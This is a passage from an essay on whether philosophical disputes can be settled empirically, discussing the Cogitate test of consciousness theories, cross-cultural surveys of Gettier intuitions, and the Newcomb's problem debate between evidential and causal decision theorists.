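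The second complaint is largely correct about the experiment, but it applies to both theories. Ferrante and colleagues concede that neither theory's core is easy to test directly, yet the signatories did not call workspace theory pseudoscience. The complaint about plants applies only to Tononi's theory. But a scientific theory can have consequences that are hard to believe, and rejecting it for that reason means arguing that it is false, not that it is unscientific.

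Some of the strongest reactions came from people who did not share Tononi's view. ScienceAlert quoted Chalmers as writing that the theory has many problems, but that calling it pseudoscience was "like dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, a neuroscientific essay in The Intrinsic Perspective defending the theory, warned of a "consciousness winter", in which people who think nobody should study consciousness would use the letter to support their case. The essay argues that this attitude, over much of the twentieth century, set neuroscience back by decades.

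The critics set out their objections more fully in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. In their reply, *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues argue that the accusation exposes a crisis in the field's dominant approach, computational functionalism, according to which a system is conscious because of the computations it performs. They instead start from consciousness itself and ask what could physically account for it. In the same journal, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the charge and looked for lessons for the field from the quarrel.

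In less than two years, a dispute about the front and back of the brain had become one about where a theory of consciousness should begin and what makes it scientific. According to the third step in the case for pessimism, philosophers habitually shift their disputes in this way. Kahneman and Hertwig had argued about how to design an experiment, but neither had questioned whether the other's theory was science. However, many of the letter's signatories had taken no part in Cogitate, and those who had signed Cogitate's protocol kept working together.

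### What no scan was designed to test

Tononi's axioms are claims about what every experience must be like, and he supports them by reflecting on experience. The step from the axioms to physics is even harder to test. Someone can agree that experience is unified and still ask why the physical system behind it must be unified in the way that phi measures. Chalmers thinks bridging premises of this sort keep philosophers from reaching agreement.

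The theory's implications for simple physical systems raise the same difficulty. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a large enough arrangement of simple logic gates could have a higher phi than a human brain, even if it did nothing that anyone would call intelligent. He took this to refute the theory. Tononi replied that a suitable grid of gates would be conscious, and that people's intuitions to the contrary were a poor guide. His position resembles that of the compatibilist who accepts that Anna signs freely although she could not have done anything else. Both accept a conclusion that their opponents find absurd, and neither has to deny any measurement.

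A brain scan cannot settle whether a grid of logic gates could be conscious, because researchers learn which brain activity goes with consciousness from people who can tell them what they see. Cogitate's neutral researchers checked that participants had been conscious of the irrelevant pictures by giving a separate group a surprise memory test, but they could not give such a test to a grid of logic gates.

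Workspace theory also includes an untested philosophical claim. The philosopher Ned Block distinguishes access consciousness, which is having information available for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience feels like. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures* (Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2026), even if ignition perfectly explained how information becomes available, we would still learn nothing directly about how experience feels. A workspace theorist can answer that consciousness is nothing more than information being widely available in the right way. Critics will say that this leaves out what they wanted explained, and both sides can accept all of Cogitate's results.

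Some experiments would test the theories' central claims more directly. Integrated information theory implies that people whose prefrontal cortex was temporarily disabled would still experience faces, losing at most the aspects that this region itself contributes. Workspace theorists would expect them to lose much more. But a person in that condition might be unable to report anything. A workspace theorist could take the silence as evidence that the experience was gone, while Tononi could take it as evidence that only the ability to report it was gone. They would need to agree on a sign of consciousness that does not depend on report, but their theories give them different reasons for trusting any candidate.

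The theories also disagree about neurons that are silent but able to fire. For Tononi, what these neurons could do contributes to phi, so disabling them should change a person's experience even though their activity stays the same. Workspace theory seems to give no reason to expect a change, since silent neurons broadcast nothing. An experiment that disabled them would test a consequence of the core of Tononi's theory rather than a guess about where in the brain phi is highest.

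### Whether the project narrowed the dispute

Cogitate arguably improved matters by giving each side specific results to explain. Before the project, researchers usually tested their own theory with one recording method, and which theory a study supported depended heavily on its design. Both sides now have a large public dataset from experiments they helped plan. The results make it hard to deny that the prefrontal cortex carries some information about what people see, even when what they see is irrelevant to their task. Workspace theorists must explain whether the prefrontal cortex broadcasts everything in experience or only fairly abstract features such as category. Tononi's side must explain how the brain retains information about a picture's orientation when the signal at the back of the brain fades after about half a second.

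Sceptics can reply that these problems concern parts of the theories that their supporters can replace. Ferrante and colleagues say that a theorist could change the proposed brain mechanism and keep the core of the theory. Integrated information theory was particularly well protected on the first prediction, which the preregistration classed as non-critical because the theory is about how a network affects itself and not about what an outside observer can read from it. Boly, Koch and Tononi also allow that some prefrontal regions could belong to the conscious network if they have the right kind of connections.

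Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige identify a further weakness. Higher-order theories explain consciousness by the brain's representation of its own states, and some of them share the workspace theory's prediction about the prefrontal cortex. An adversarial test therefore counts against a type of prediction rather than a single theory. If two theories are both wrong about the prefrontal cortex, the experiment gives no reason to prefer either.

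Each assessment seems right about a different part of the dispute. Cogitate made the disagreement about brain mechanisms more precise but barely changed the disagreement about what consciousness is. Whether the theories improved depends on whether their supporters use their excuses to make new predictions, as Kahneman's protocol encourages, or only to explain old results.

There are some signs of the better outcome. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan for testing the two theories in monkeys and mice. Koch and Tononi signed it, as did Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop workspace theory. In animals, researchers can place electrodes where the test needs them instead of where a patient's treatment requires them, so anyone who complained about the 12 electrodes can instead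 predict what better coverage will reveal.

Tononi has also joined a collaboration called INTREPID, which Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Integrated Information Theory (IIT) and Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* lists as one of five in its series. His opponents there, Karl Friston and Cyriel Pennartz, favour predictive processing, on which perception depends on the brain's predictions about its sensory input. All three helped write a 2025 review comparing their theories, *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness* (Corcoran, Haun and colleagues). Writing a joint review may require opponents to agree on how to describe each theory, which is useful preparation for testing them.

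### Who changed their mind

There is no sign that any leading advocate has given up either theory. In February 2026 Dehaene was still presenting ignition as a signature of conscious access, in his Collège de France lecture *L'ignition, une signature cérébrale de l'accès à la conscience*. In 1998 Koch bet Chalmers that neuroscientists would find a clear neural signature of consciousness within 25 years, and in June 2023 he admitted that he had lost. But he was conceding that the question was still open, not that Tononi's theory was wrong.

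Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that Anil Seth, a neuroscientist in neither camp, thought the advocates unlikely to change their minds. Melloni does not think they have to for the test to succeed. When the full results appeared, she told the news service idw that the purpose was not to declare a winner. She and her colleagues invite readers to weigh the evidence themselves, so readers are the ones who need to be able to change their minds. This fits Kahneman's view that onlookers can learn from a result even when the person it counts against explains it away.

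It also makes success hard to measure, because nobody recorded what those readers believed beforehand. Some prominent ones have lost patience with both theories. In October 2026, the consciousness researchers Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued that grand theories of consciousness have not proved useful (Highfield, 2026, *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*). But both had already signed the letter of 2023, so Cogitate probably did little to cause their doubts.

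Another challenge from closer to the project, The Transmitter's *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), argues that the field has reached an impasse because researchers assume that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. Cogitate's test depended on something like this assumption, since it looked for brain activity that would represent each feature of a picture for as long as somebody saw it. If the assumption is wrong, both sides made the same mistake, and no result of the experiment they agreed on would have revealed it.

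## Surveys of intuitions about knowledge

Philosophers who ask what knowledge is usually argue from judgments about imagined cases. They describe someone's situation, ask whether that person knows a particular fact, and reject any definition that conflicts with their judgment. If these judgments are evidence, anyone can collect more of them with a questionnaire. Experimental philosophers have been doing this since about 2000, so the dispute over knowledge is a good test of whether philosophers can acquire shared data.

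Linguists also rely on intuitions. According to Stich and Tobia, in *Intuition and Its Critics*, analytic philosophers of the twentieth century rarely used the word "intuition" until Noam Chomsky and his followers made it popular in linguistics. A linguist asks native speakers whether a sentence is grammatical and treats their immediate answers as evidence about the language. This makes sense because speakers collectively determine what is grammatical, but it is less clear that they determine what knowledge is.

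### Smith and the ten coins

The definition of knowledge as justified true belief has three parts. Someone knows a proposition if and only if:

1. the proposition is true;
2. she believes it;
3. she is justified in believing it.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, Gettier (1963) argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that if she is justified in believing one thing and correctly deduces another from it, she is justified in believing that too. Defenders of the definition of knowledge as justified true belief would normally grant both assumptions.

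Suppose Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his own pocket, but he doesn't know either of these things. His belief is true, and he has good evidence for it. But he does not seem to know it, because it is true owing to the coins in his own pocket, which he has never counted.

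In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and deduces that either Jones owns a Ford or their friend Brown is in Barcelona. Jones is actually driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

Most philosophers who read the paper accepted that the definition had a problem. Part of the reason must be that the argument assumes so little. Anyone who rejects it has to say that Smith knows, or that his excellent evidence does not justify his belief, and both sound wrong. The method also works against many repaired definitions, since a critic only has to describe someone who has good evidence for a falsehood and a related belief that is true by luck. Philosophers could also drop the definition and keep nearly everything else they believed, whereas a compatibilist who accepts the argument about Anna has to change her whole view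 of freedom.

Philosophers did not agree on a replacement for the old definition. They proposed dozens of extra conditions, none of which won wide acceptance, and some concluded that nobody can define knowledge in simpler terms. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, a minority still favoured the old definition. Even so, Horvath (2022) notes in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* that philosophers typically regard Gettier's refutation as one of the greatest successes of arguing from cases.

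### The Buick and the Pontiac

Gettier relied on readers to agree that Smith does not know. In *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001) asked whether people outside the philosophers' own culture would agree. The psychologist Richard Nisbett and his colleagues had found that East Asians are more inclined than Westerners to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. This gave the three philosophers reason to expect disagreement, because a Gettier case closely resembles an ordinary case of knowledge and differs mainly in how the belief came to be true.

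In one survey, students at Rutgers University in New Jersey read a story about a man named Bob. He believes that his friend Jill has an American car, because she has owned a Buick for years. He does not know that the Buick was stolen, or that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to say whether Bob really knows that Jill drives an American car or only believes it.

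They also used other stories. In one, a falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that his estimates of the temperature are always right, though he doesn't know this. In a variant, scientists sent by the elders of a man's community rewire his brain. In another, a father correctly identifies a zebra but could not have told it apart from a cleverly painted mule. In the last, a man correctly believes that nicotine alone does not cause cancer, based on evidence that tobacco companies could have faked but did not.

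| Share answering "really knows" | Western | East Asian | Indian subcontinent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jill's car | 26% of 66 | 57% of 23 | 61% of 23 |
| Temperature (rock) | 32% of 189 | 12% of 25 | not reported |
| Temperature (elders) | 35% of 217 | 25% of 20 | not reported |
| Zebra | 31% of 62 | not reported | 50% of 24 |
| Nicotine | 11% of 66 | not reported | 30% of 23 |

Most Western students gave Gettier's verdict about Jill's car, and most of the other students rejected it. Among adults surveyed in New Brunswick, New Jersey, answers also varied with education. Half of those who had never been to college said that the man in the nicotine story knows, compared with 17% of those who had.

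Weinberg, Nichols and Stich suggested that East Asians respond more than Westerners do to what a community shares or approves. They noted that the gap between the two groups in the temperature story was no longer statistically significant when elders arranged the rewiring. But the 20 East Asians who read that version still ascribed knowledge less often than Westerners did, and the sample is too small to show whether the gap closed or only shrank.

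Weinberg, Nichols and Stich called their results preliminary and said they wanted only to shift the burden of argument. If philosophers reason from the intuitions of educated Westerners, they may be presenting one group's idea of knowledge as a standard for everyone. The paper recommends answering a professor who appeals to "our" intuitions with "What do you mean 'we'?" But the surveys also found some agreement. Almost nobody in any group tested thought that a man knows how a coin will land when he has only a "special feeling" that happens to be right.

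### What happened when others repeated the survey

Writers outside philosophy departments soon began citing the numbers. A 2012 online essay, *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way*, included the percentages for Jill's car among its evidence that a basic assumption of philosophical method was wrong.

By 2015 Hamid Seyedsayamdost, Minsun Kim and Yuan Yuan, and Jennifer Nagel and her colleagues had each failed to find the differences between ethnic groups. John Turri presented one of the original stories in stages to 27 people in India, and 85% of them denied that the character had knowledge. But some of these samples were as small as the original ones, and Nagel's included only 24 East Asians. Nearly all the participants in this research lived in English-speaking countries, and they all answered in English.

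In *Gettier Across Cultures*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2015) surveyed people in the United States (in English), Brazil (in Portuguese), India (in Bengali) and Japan (in Japanese). In one of the survey's two Gettier cases, Paul's wife is late home. A hospital tells him that it has admitted a patient with her name, and he sets off to see her. The patient is another woman, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. The other Gettier case was about a colleague's faked holiday. For comparison, the survey also included a story of ordinary knowledge and one of false belief.

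They asked participants whether the character knows, and also asked them to choose between saying that he knows and saying that he feels as if he knows but does not actually know. On the second question, between 65% and 95% denied knowledge in the Gettier cases, depending on the country and the story, and the countries did not differ significantly. The wording alone does not explain these denials, because far fewer participants denied knowledge when they saw the same wording after the story of ordinary knowledge.

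On the simpler question, most Americans, Brazilians and Japanese again denied knowledge, but almost two thirds of the Bengali speakers said that the characters knew. Machery and colleagues attribute this to the Bengali verb *jáná*, which does not always distinguish knowing from believing. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the answers, so it needs a separate test. The final sample was also small, at 245 of the 521 people surveyed, including 40 in India. The researchers excluded many of the others for judging a character's belief unjustified, although including them changed the results little.

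Bigger studies followed. Machery (2017) and a large team tested people at 24 sites in 23 countries, using 17 languages, and again found that people shared Gettier's verdict. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 4,724 people in 19 regions and found that they were 1.86 times more likely to ascribe knowledge in an ordinary case than in a matching Gettier case. This is good evidence that luck makes people less willing to say that someone knows, but the ratio is consistent with many people still saying so in Gettier cases.

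The size of the effect also depended on the story. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman had already found that many people ascribe knowledge in Gettier cases where the character's original evidence was genuine. In their example, Peter leaves his watch on a table, and while he showers, a burglar swaps it for a plastic one. Peter still believes, correctly, that there is a watch on the table. In *Authentic and Apparent Evidence Gettier Cases Across American and Indian Nationalities*, Gonnerman, Singh and Toomey compared such cases with ones where the evidence only appeared genuine. Not all of their results were consistent with the effect being the same in both countries.

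Few researchers would now cite the case of Jill's car as proof that cultures have opposite ideas of knowledge. Most people in very different societies give the same verdict on at least some Gettier cases. Consistent with this, the Buddhist philosopher Dharmottara discussed similar cases in eighth-century India. In one, a thirsty traveller sees a mirage, walks to the spot and by luck finds water under a rock.

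Stephen Stich co-wrote both the 2001 paper and the four-country study. In the later paper, he and his colleagues say that their findings remove one of the crucial pieces of evidence for the challenge he had helped to launch. This is a much clearer change of position than most adversarial collaborations in psychology have produced, but he did not give up the wider challenge. Machery and colleagues note that cultures do differ over some other thought experiments, such as one about whom the name "Gödel" would refer to if somebody else had proved Gödel's theorem. Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, reads the research as showing mostly agreement, while Stich and Machery maintain that differences between groups are common.

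### Whose intuitions count

While some researchers checked the results, others denied that the results mattered. Ernest Sosa objected that people from different backgrounds may fill in a story differently. For instance, a reader who assumes that Jill would only buy an American car may think that Bob is hardly relying on luck. That reader and a philosopher would then be answering different questions, and both could be right.

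The most popular objection, the expertise defence, holds that only professional philosophers' judgments count, because they have practised drawing fine distinctions and know what a thought experiment is for. On this view, philosophers need not poll the public about knowledge, just as physicists do not poll the public about how objects fall. If the defence is right, almost all the early surveys are irrelevant, because their participants were mostly undergraduates.

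The comparison with physics is not very convincing, because a philosopher who misjudges a Gettier case such as Smith's doesn't get the kind of feedback that a chess player usually gets within a few moves of misjudging a position. Starmans and Friedman did find that philosophers judge Gettier cases very differently from academics in other fields. This could be a sign of skill, or it could be that philosophy courses teach students the standard answers or drive away those who don't share them, as Weinberg, Nichols and Stich had suspected.

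Horvath distinguishes two models of expertise. On what he calls the master model, experts judge cases in their field far better than other people do. On the immunity model, they are only less easily swayed by irrelevant factors, such as the order in which they read the cases. Mastery is hard to test without knowing the right answers, but researchers can test for immunity without them by changing the order of the cases.

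In a 2012 study, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave moral scenarios in different orders to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. Changing the order shifted the philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. Although the order was irrelevant, it also affected which general moral principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards.

In 2015 Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers do better when they take their time. They made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the scenario. The scenarios were the trolley problem and a puzzle from Tversky and Kahneman, in which people choose between ways of fighting a disease. People tend to choose differently if they read that 200 of 600 patients will live than if they read that 400 will die, although the outcome is the same. Philosophers were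 as susceptible as other academics to the order of the scenarios and their wording. The delay didn't reduce these effects, and neither did having a settled opinion or claiming expertise on the issue.

These experiments are strong evidence against immunity in ethics, but they did not include any Gettier cases. Judgments about knowledge may be steadier. Early experiments suggested that the order of the stories affects people's answers about the man with the rewired brain, but three much larger replications found those answers stable. The expertise defence therefore has less support than its popularity suggests, though nobody has shown that philosophers' judgments about Gettier cases are unreliable.

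Horvath himself defended it in print in 2010. Here too, experiments changed a proponent's mind, and by 2022 he had concluded that the kind of intuitive expertise it requires is "largely a myth".

Others have suggested that the judgments that matter are those people reach after long discussion. Weinberg, Nichols and Stich conceded that these might converge, but saw no evidence that they would. Testing the idea properly could be awkward. In a remark quoted in the discussion of *Intuitions Aren't Shared That Way*, the Harvard philosopher Richard Moran imagines an experiment that amounts to a philosophy course, in which the experimenters let participants ask questions, assign them reading, meet them several times a week and comment on their written answers.

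### Whether philosophers rely on intuitions at all

In books published in 2012 and 2015, Herman Cappelen and Max Deutsch argue from close readings of well-known papers that philosophers support their verdicts about cases with arguments, not intuitions. Both the surveyors and their critics had assumed that philosophers use intuitions as evidence. If Cappelen and Deutsch are right, a survey of intuitions tests something that philosophers were not relying on.

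Gettier's text gives them some support. He says it is clear that Smith's true belief about the man who will get the job is not knowledge, because the coins in Smith's pocket make it true, whereas Smith based it on a count of the coins in Jones's. A reader can assess that reason without consulting her intuitions about Smith. In the Barcelona case, however, Gettier describes Brown's whereabouts as the sheerest coincidence and then simply states that Smith does not know.

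The obvious reply is that the argument relies on a claim that also needs support. Someone who thinks that Bob knows about Jill's car can ask why a mismatch between a person's evidence and what makes her belief true should rule out knowledge. Gettier's defender then needs a further premise, perhaps that nobody knows anything by luck, and it is natural to suspect that people accept this premise because of how cases like Smith's strike them. Deutsch answers that arguments in every subject have to stop somewhere, and that a premise can be a good place to stop even if nobody supports it with an intuition.

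Horvath sides with Cappelen and Deutsch. He also recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, even when they have strong intuitions, because readers can examine an argument more easily than an intuition.

Even if he is right, surveys can provide evidence about whether an argument will end a dispute. Gettier's reasoning might be sound, but if half his readers had rejected the premise about luck, it would have divided them as arguments about free will do. Surveys are a fair way to find out whether a claim is a consensus premise in Chalmers's sense.

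### Conflict within one person

Most people who ran or criticised these surveys assumed that someone who answers "knows" has a different intuition from someone who answers "only believes". Knobe (2026) argues in *Conflicting Intuitions* that this is often wrong in long-running philosophical debates, because many people have both intuitions and choose one when a questionnaire forces them to.

His main example is a dispute about rules. A town forbids making music at home after midnight within 50 feet of another person, and a woman comes home late and sings to herself almost inaudibly. She has broken the rule as written but has done nothing that it was meant to prevent. In a study by Brian Flanagan and colleagues, each participant judged four cases in which a rule's text conflicted with its purpose. Most followed the text in some cases and the purpose in others.

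This is weaker evidence than it looks. A person might follow the text in one case and the purpose in another without feeling torn over either, and Knobe allows for this possibility. He therefore gives more direct evidence from studies that let people express both views:

- Free will: in a study of 5,268 people, about half said that someone in a deterministic world can have free will, and half said the opposite. But when Oisín Deery and colleagues asked people to rate compatibilist and incompatibilist statements separately, most agreed with both.
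- The Ship of Theseus: an owner gradually replaces every plank of a ship, then builds another ship from the old planks. Asked which is the original, people in most countries are divided. Vilius Dranseika added the option that it makes sense to say this of either ship, and most people chose it.

Both results have other possible explanations. Survey respondents tend to agree with whatever they read, which would also explain why those who agreed more with one set of free-will statements agreed more with the other. Someone who accepts both ships may have noticed that "the same ship" can mean two things, and may feel no conflict. Knobe rates the evidence as moderate and expects that in some cases people really have different intuitions.

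He and Ivar Hannikainen have since looked directly for conflict within individuals. *Talk* (Bauer, 2026), the announcement of a lecture they gave in April, reports that they asked people about fifteen thought experiments and tracked their mouse movements, which can reveal a pull towards the answer a person does not choose. They found such conflict, and the more popular an answer was, the more it attracted people who rejected it. If this holds for Gettier cases, the minority who say that Smith knows should feel more pull towards Gettier's verdict than the majority feel towards the minority's answer.

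None of the examples in Knobe's article is about knowledge, but the four-country study shows a hint of the same pattern. Almost two thirds of the Bengali speakers said, in answer to the simple question, that the characters knew. On the other question, at least 65% of the same group said that the characters only felt as if they knew. So more than a quarter must have given both answers about the same story. Perhaps they were using two senses of *jáná*, as Machery and colleagues think, or perhaps they were inclined towards both answers and the second question changed which one they gave.

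If Knobe is right, the percentages in these surveys matter much less than they seemed to. Even when most people disagree with a philosopher, they would have started with the same two intuitions as she did and chosen the other one after a few seconds' thought. Her opponents in the profession may have done the same after years of thought. Both sides would then share more data than pessimists about philosophy expect.

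Philosophers would still have to decide what to do with the conflict. Knobe describes two possibilities. Sometimes both intuitions may be true in different senses, and people agree that the singing woman broke the rule "in a narrow sense" but did not truly break it. In other cases the two cannot both be true, and the conflict shows only that there is a problem to solve. Philosophers can learn from such shared data what a theory of knowledge has to explain, but not which intuition it should reject.

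### Evidence about knowledge or about a concept

Whether surveys are evidence about the nature of knowledge depends on what a theory of knowledge is supposed to describe. In his later work, Alvin Goldman treats intuitions as evidence about concepts, by which he means the mental representations that cause people to judge cases as they do. Surveys are plainly relevant to that project. In a comment that Weinberg, Nichols and Stich quote, Joel Pust observes that this approach makes intuitions trustworthy by using them to support a more modest kind of claim. Intuitions are then evidence of how people think about justified belief, but philosophers had wanted to know what makes a belief justified.

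A philosopher with the more ambitious aim can accept all the figures from the 24 sites and still deny that they are evidence about knowledge. But she cannot consistently dismiss the Rutgers students' answers in the 2001 study as evidence against Gettier and now cite the answers of people in 23 countries in his favour. More questionnaires would not resolve her dispute with Goldman, because the two disagree about what the questionnaires measure.

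## Newcomb's problem and the dispute over what counts as success

People who disagree about a Gettier case may have filled in the story differently, or may disagree about what intuitions are evidence of. Disagreement about Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, is harder to explain. Both sides accept every stated fact and all the arithmetic but disagree about what to do. The puzzle even seems to provide a neutral way to settle the dispute, because the players win money and anyone can count it.

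### Two boxes and a predictor

The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A player is presented with a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only the opaque one.

Yesterday a predictor with an excellent record forecast the player's choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. She knows all this, and she knows that nobody can change the contents now.

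| | He expected one box | He expected both |
|---|---|---|
| She takes only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| She takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to the online encyclopedia entry *Newcomb's problem*, Nozick wrote that almost everyone finds the answer "perfectly clear and obvious", but that they divide almost evenly over which answer is right. Many on each side think the other side is just being silly.

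### Two ways to calculate

Evidential decision theorists, who follow the work of Richard Jeffrey, treat a choice as evidence about what the player will get. They weight each outcome by its probability given that she makes that choice. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice she makes. The expected winnings are then:

- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000(1 − p) + 1,000

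If p is 0.99, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000. The two are equal when 2,000,000p = 1,001,000, or p = 0.5005. By this calculation, the player should take one box even if the predictor is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Causal decision theorists count only what a choice would bring about. The million is either in the box or not, and nothing the player does now can affect that. Let q be the probability, in her view, that it is there. The expected winnings are:

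- one box: 1,000,000q
- both boxes: 1,000,000q + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whatever q is. A friend who could see into the opaque box from behind would want her to take both, whether he saw a million or nothing. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another if it is better in every situation the player might be in and cannot affect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* presents Nozick's example as a conflict between two standard principles of choice, that people should take the dominant option and that they should maximise expected utility.

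Causal theorists also support their view with everyday examples. People who see a therapist are more likely to be anxious, so booking an appointment is evidence of anxiety. A simple evidential calculation could therefore count against booking one, which is absurd, because staying away would not make anyone calmer. Evidential theorists usually reply that a person already knows how anxious she feels, so the booking tells her nothing new. This reply does not help with Newcomb's problem, where the player's choice is still evidence about a box she cannot see into.

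The theories also disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. Each of two isolated players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. If the players are likely to reason alike, each player's cooperation is evidence that the other will cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a player who uses probabilities conditional on their own choice will cooperate, while one who uses causal probabilities will not.

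### Who ends up richer

The obvious way to decide between the theories is to see whose followers make more money. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, people who take one box average $990,000 and people who take both average $11,000. Lewis, a two-boxer, reported in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that one-boxers sometimes taunt two-boxers by asking why they aren't rich if they are so smart.

Arif Ahmed and Huw Price later turned the taunt into a more careful argument. They argue that one-boxers make more on average and that everyone can see this in advance. Causal theorists therefore recommend a choice that foreseeably does worse, and Ahmed and Price conclude that it cannot be rational to follow them.

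Gibbard and Harper (1978) gave the two-boxers' standard reply in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They argued that if a good predictor of behaviour richly rewards people he expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth does not make their choice rational. Lewis added that he and his fellow two-boxers never had the chance to take a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational".

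Lewis then considered whether one-boxers have to accept this reply, and concluded that they do not. He imagined a predictor who changes sides. From now on he will leave the million only for people he expects to make the choice that evidential theorists consider irrational, whichever that is. There are three possibilities:

1. The irrational choice is to take one box. Then people who take one box will almost certainly find a million and people who take both will not, so evidential theorists must recommend taking one box.
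2. The irrational choice is to take both. Then people who take both will almost certainly find a million, so evidential theorists must recommend taking both.
3. The choices are equally good. Then neither is irrational and the predictor never leaves a million, so taking both is better by $1,000 and the choices are not equally good.

Each possibility contradicts itself, so nobody could set up this game. Evidential theorists cannot expect a choice to make people rich and also consider it irrational, since on their view that expectation is what makes a choice rational. Two-boxers who say that the predictor rewards irrationality are relying on their own account of irrationality. They can keep giving this reply, and one-boxers can keep rejecting it, without either side being inconsistent.

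Lewis called this a standoff, and Terence Horgan, who opposed causal decision theory, called it a stalemate in 1985. A leading advocate on each side thus agreed that the money does not settle the dispute. Lewis reached this conclusion by showing that his opponents could ignore his best reply.

### Why a trial with real money would not help

Playing the game for real, or simulating it on a computer, would not settle the dispute, because one-boxers and two-boxers predict the same average winnings for each choice. Einstein and Bohr also seemed to agree on every prediction until Bell looked at filters set at different angles. Nobody can hope for a similar discovery here, because the two decision theories are about what a player should do, not what will happen, and both sides will expect the same payout from each choice in any fully described game.

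An experimenter might wait until the predictor has filled the boxes, then toss a coin to decide whether each player takes one box or both. Players who had to take both would average about $1,000 more, as causal reasoning implies. Evidential theorists would expect this too, because the predictor cannot foresee the coin toss and so would be right only half the time, which is below the break-even accuracy of 0.5005.

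Both sides therefore accept two comparisons. People who choose one box are much richer than people who choose both, and whatever the boxes contain, taking both yields $1,000 more than taking one. They dispute which comparison measures rationality. Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents this dispute as a dialogue between Erica, a one-boxer, and Chloe, a two-boxer. Erica thinks that getting rich in the long run is a sign of rationality, as long as each person keeps making the same decision in the same game. Chloe replies that this comparison is unfair because the people in it had different opportunities, and that Erica had more money in front of her.

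Anyone who simulates the game has to take a side in this argument. One-boxers win if the programmer lets the predictor refill the box for each type of player, but two-boxers win if she fixes the contents and varies only the choice.

### Cases meant to break the tie

The original problem favours neither side, so philosophers have looked for other games that might. In *Riches and Rationality*, Chloe reminds Erica of a version in which both boxes are transparent. Here evidential theorists take both boxes too. A player who can already see whether the million is there learns nothing about it from her choice, so she may as well take the extra $1,000. The predictor foresees this and usually leaves out the million. The people who get rich are those who would leave the $1,000 behind even when they can see it, and they could ask Erica why she isn't rich.

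Erica can answer that somebody looking at a million faces a different choice from somebody looking at an empty box, so comparing them is unfair. Chloe said something similar about the opaque box. She and Erica disagree about whether a difference in the contents matters when the player cannot see it.

One could instead accept that money is the test of success in both games. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*, a review of a collection of essays, describes Preston Greene's "success-first" approach, which judges decision theories by how well they bring about what is ultimately valuable under idealised conditions. Applied to people's dispositions to choose, this standard favours taking one box even when both are transparent. Greene's approach is consistent, but a player who follows it will knowingly give up $1,000 and get nothing in return at that point, which many one-boxers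 would not do.

Another variation seems to count against evidential theory. Suppose the player may look into the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor is 99% accurate whether or not she looks. An evidential theorist knows that she will take both boxes if she looks and one box if she does not. Her expected winnings are $11,000 if she looks and $990,000 if she does not, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 not to look. Causal theorists think it absurd to pay so much to avoid learning what is already in a box. Evidential theorists can reply that people who look nearly always leave with only $1,000, but this returns the two sides to their original disagreement.

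In *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, Wells tries to use the taunt against evidential theorists. He defends causal theory against the original taunt by distinguishing doing well because of one's opportunities from doing well because of one's decisions. He then describes a new problem in which, he argues, evidential theorists are the ones who have to explain why they are not rich. Ahmed has disputed that they do worse in Wells's example. The disagreement is promising in one respect, since both accept that a fair comparison could count against a theory, but they still have to agree on what makes a comparison fair.

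In 2021, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer described a case meant to challenge causal theory. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. The seller has put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take, and her predictions are right 75% of the time. She can't have predicted that the buyer would take both, so at least one box must contain $3, and the buyer must think that at least one box has at least a 50% chance of containing it. A causal theorist will value that box at $1.50 or more and buy it. But a purchased box contains $3 only 25% of the time, so it is worth 75 cents on average, and causal theorists lose an average of 25 cents on each purchase.

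Some causal theorists revise their theory so that a buyer considers what she learns about her own choice while she deliberates. A more stubborn causal theorist could reply that people who decline to buy usually leave behind two boxes with $3 in each. Two-boxers make the same reply about the million, but it sounds less convincing here because causal theorists end up with less than they started with.

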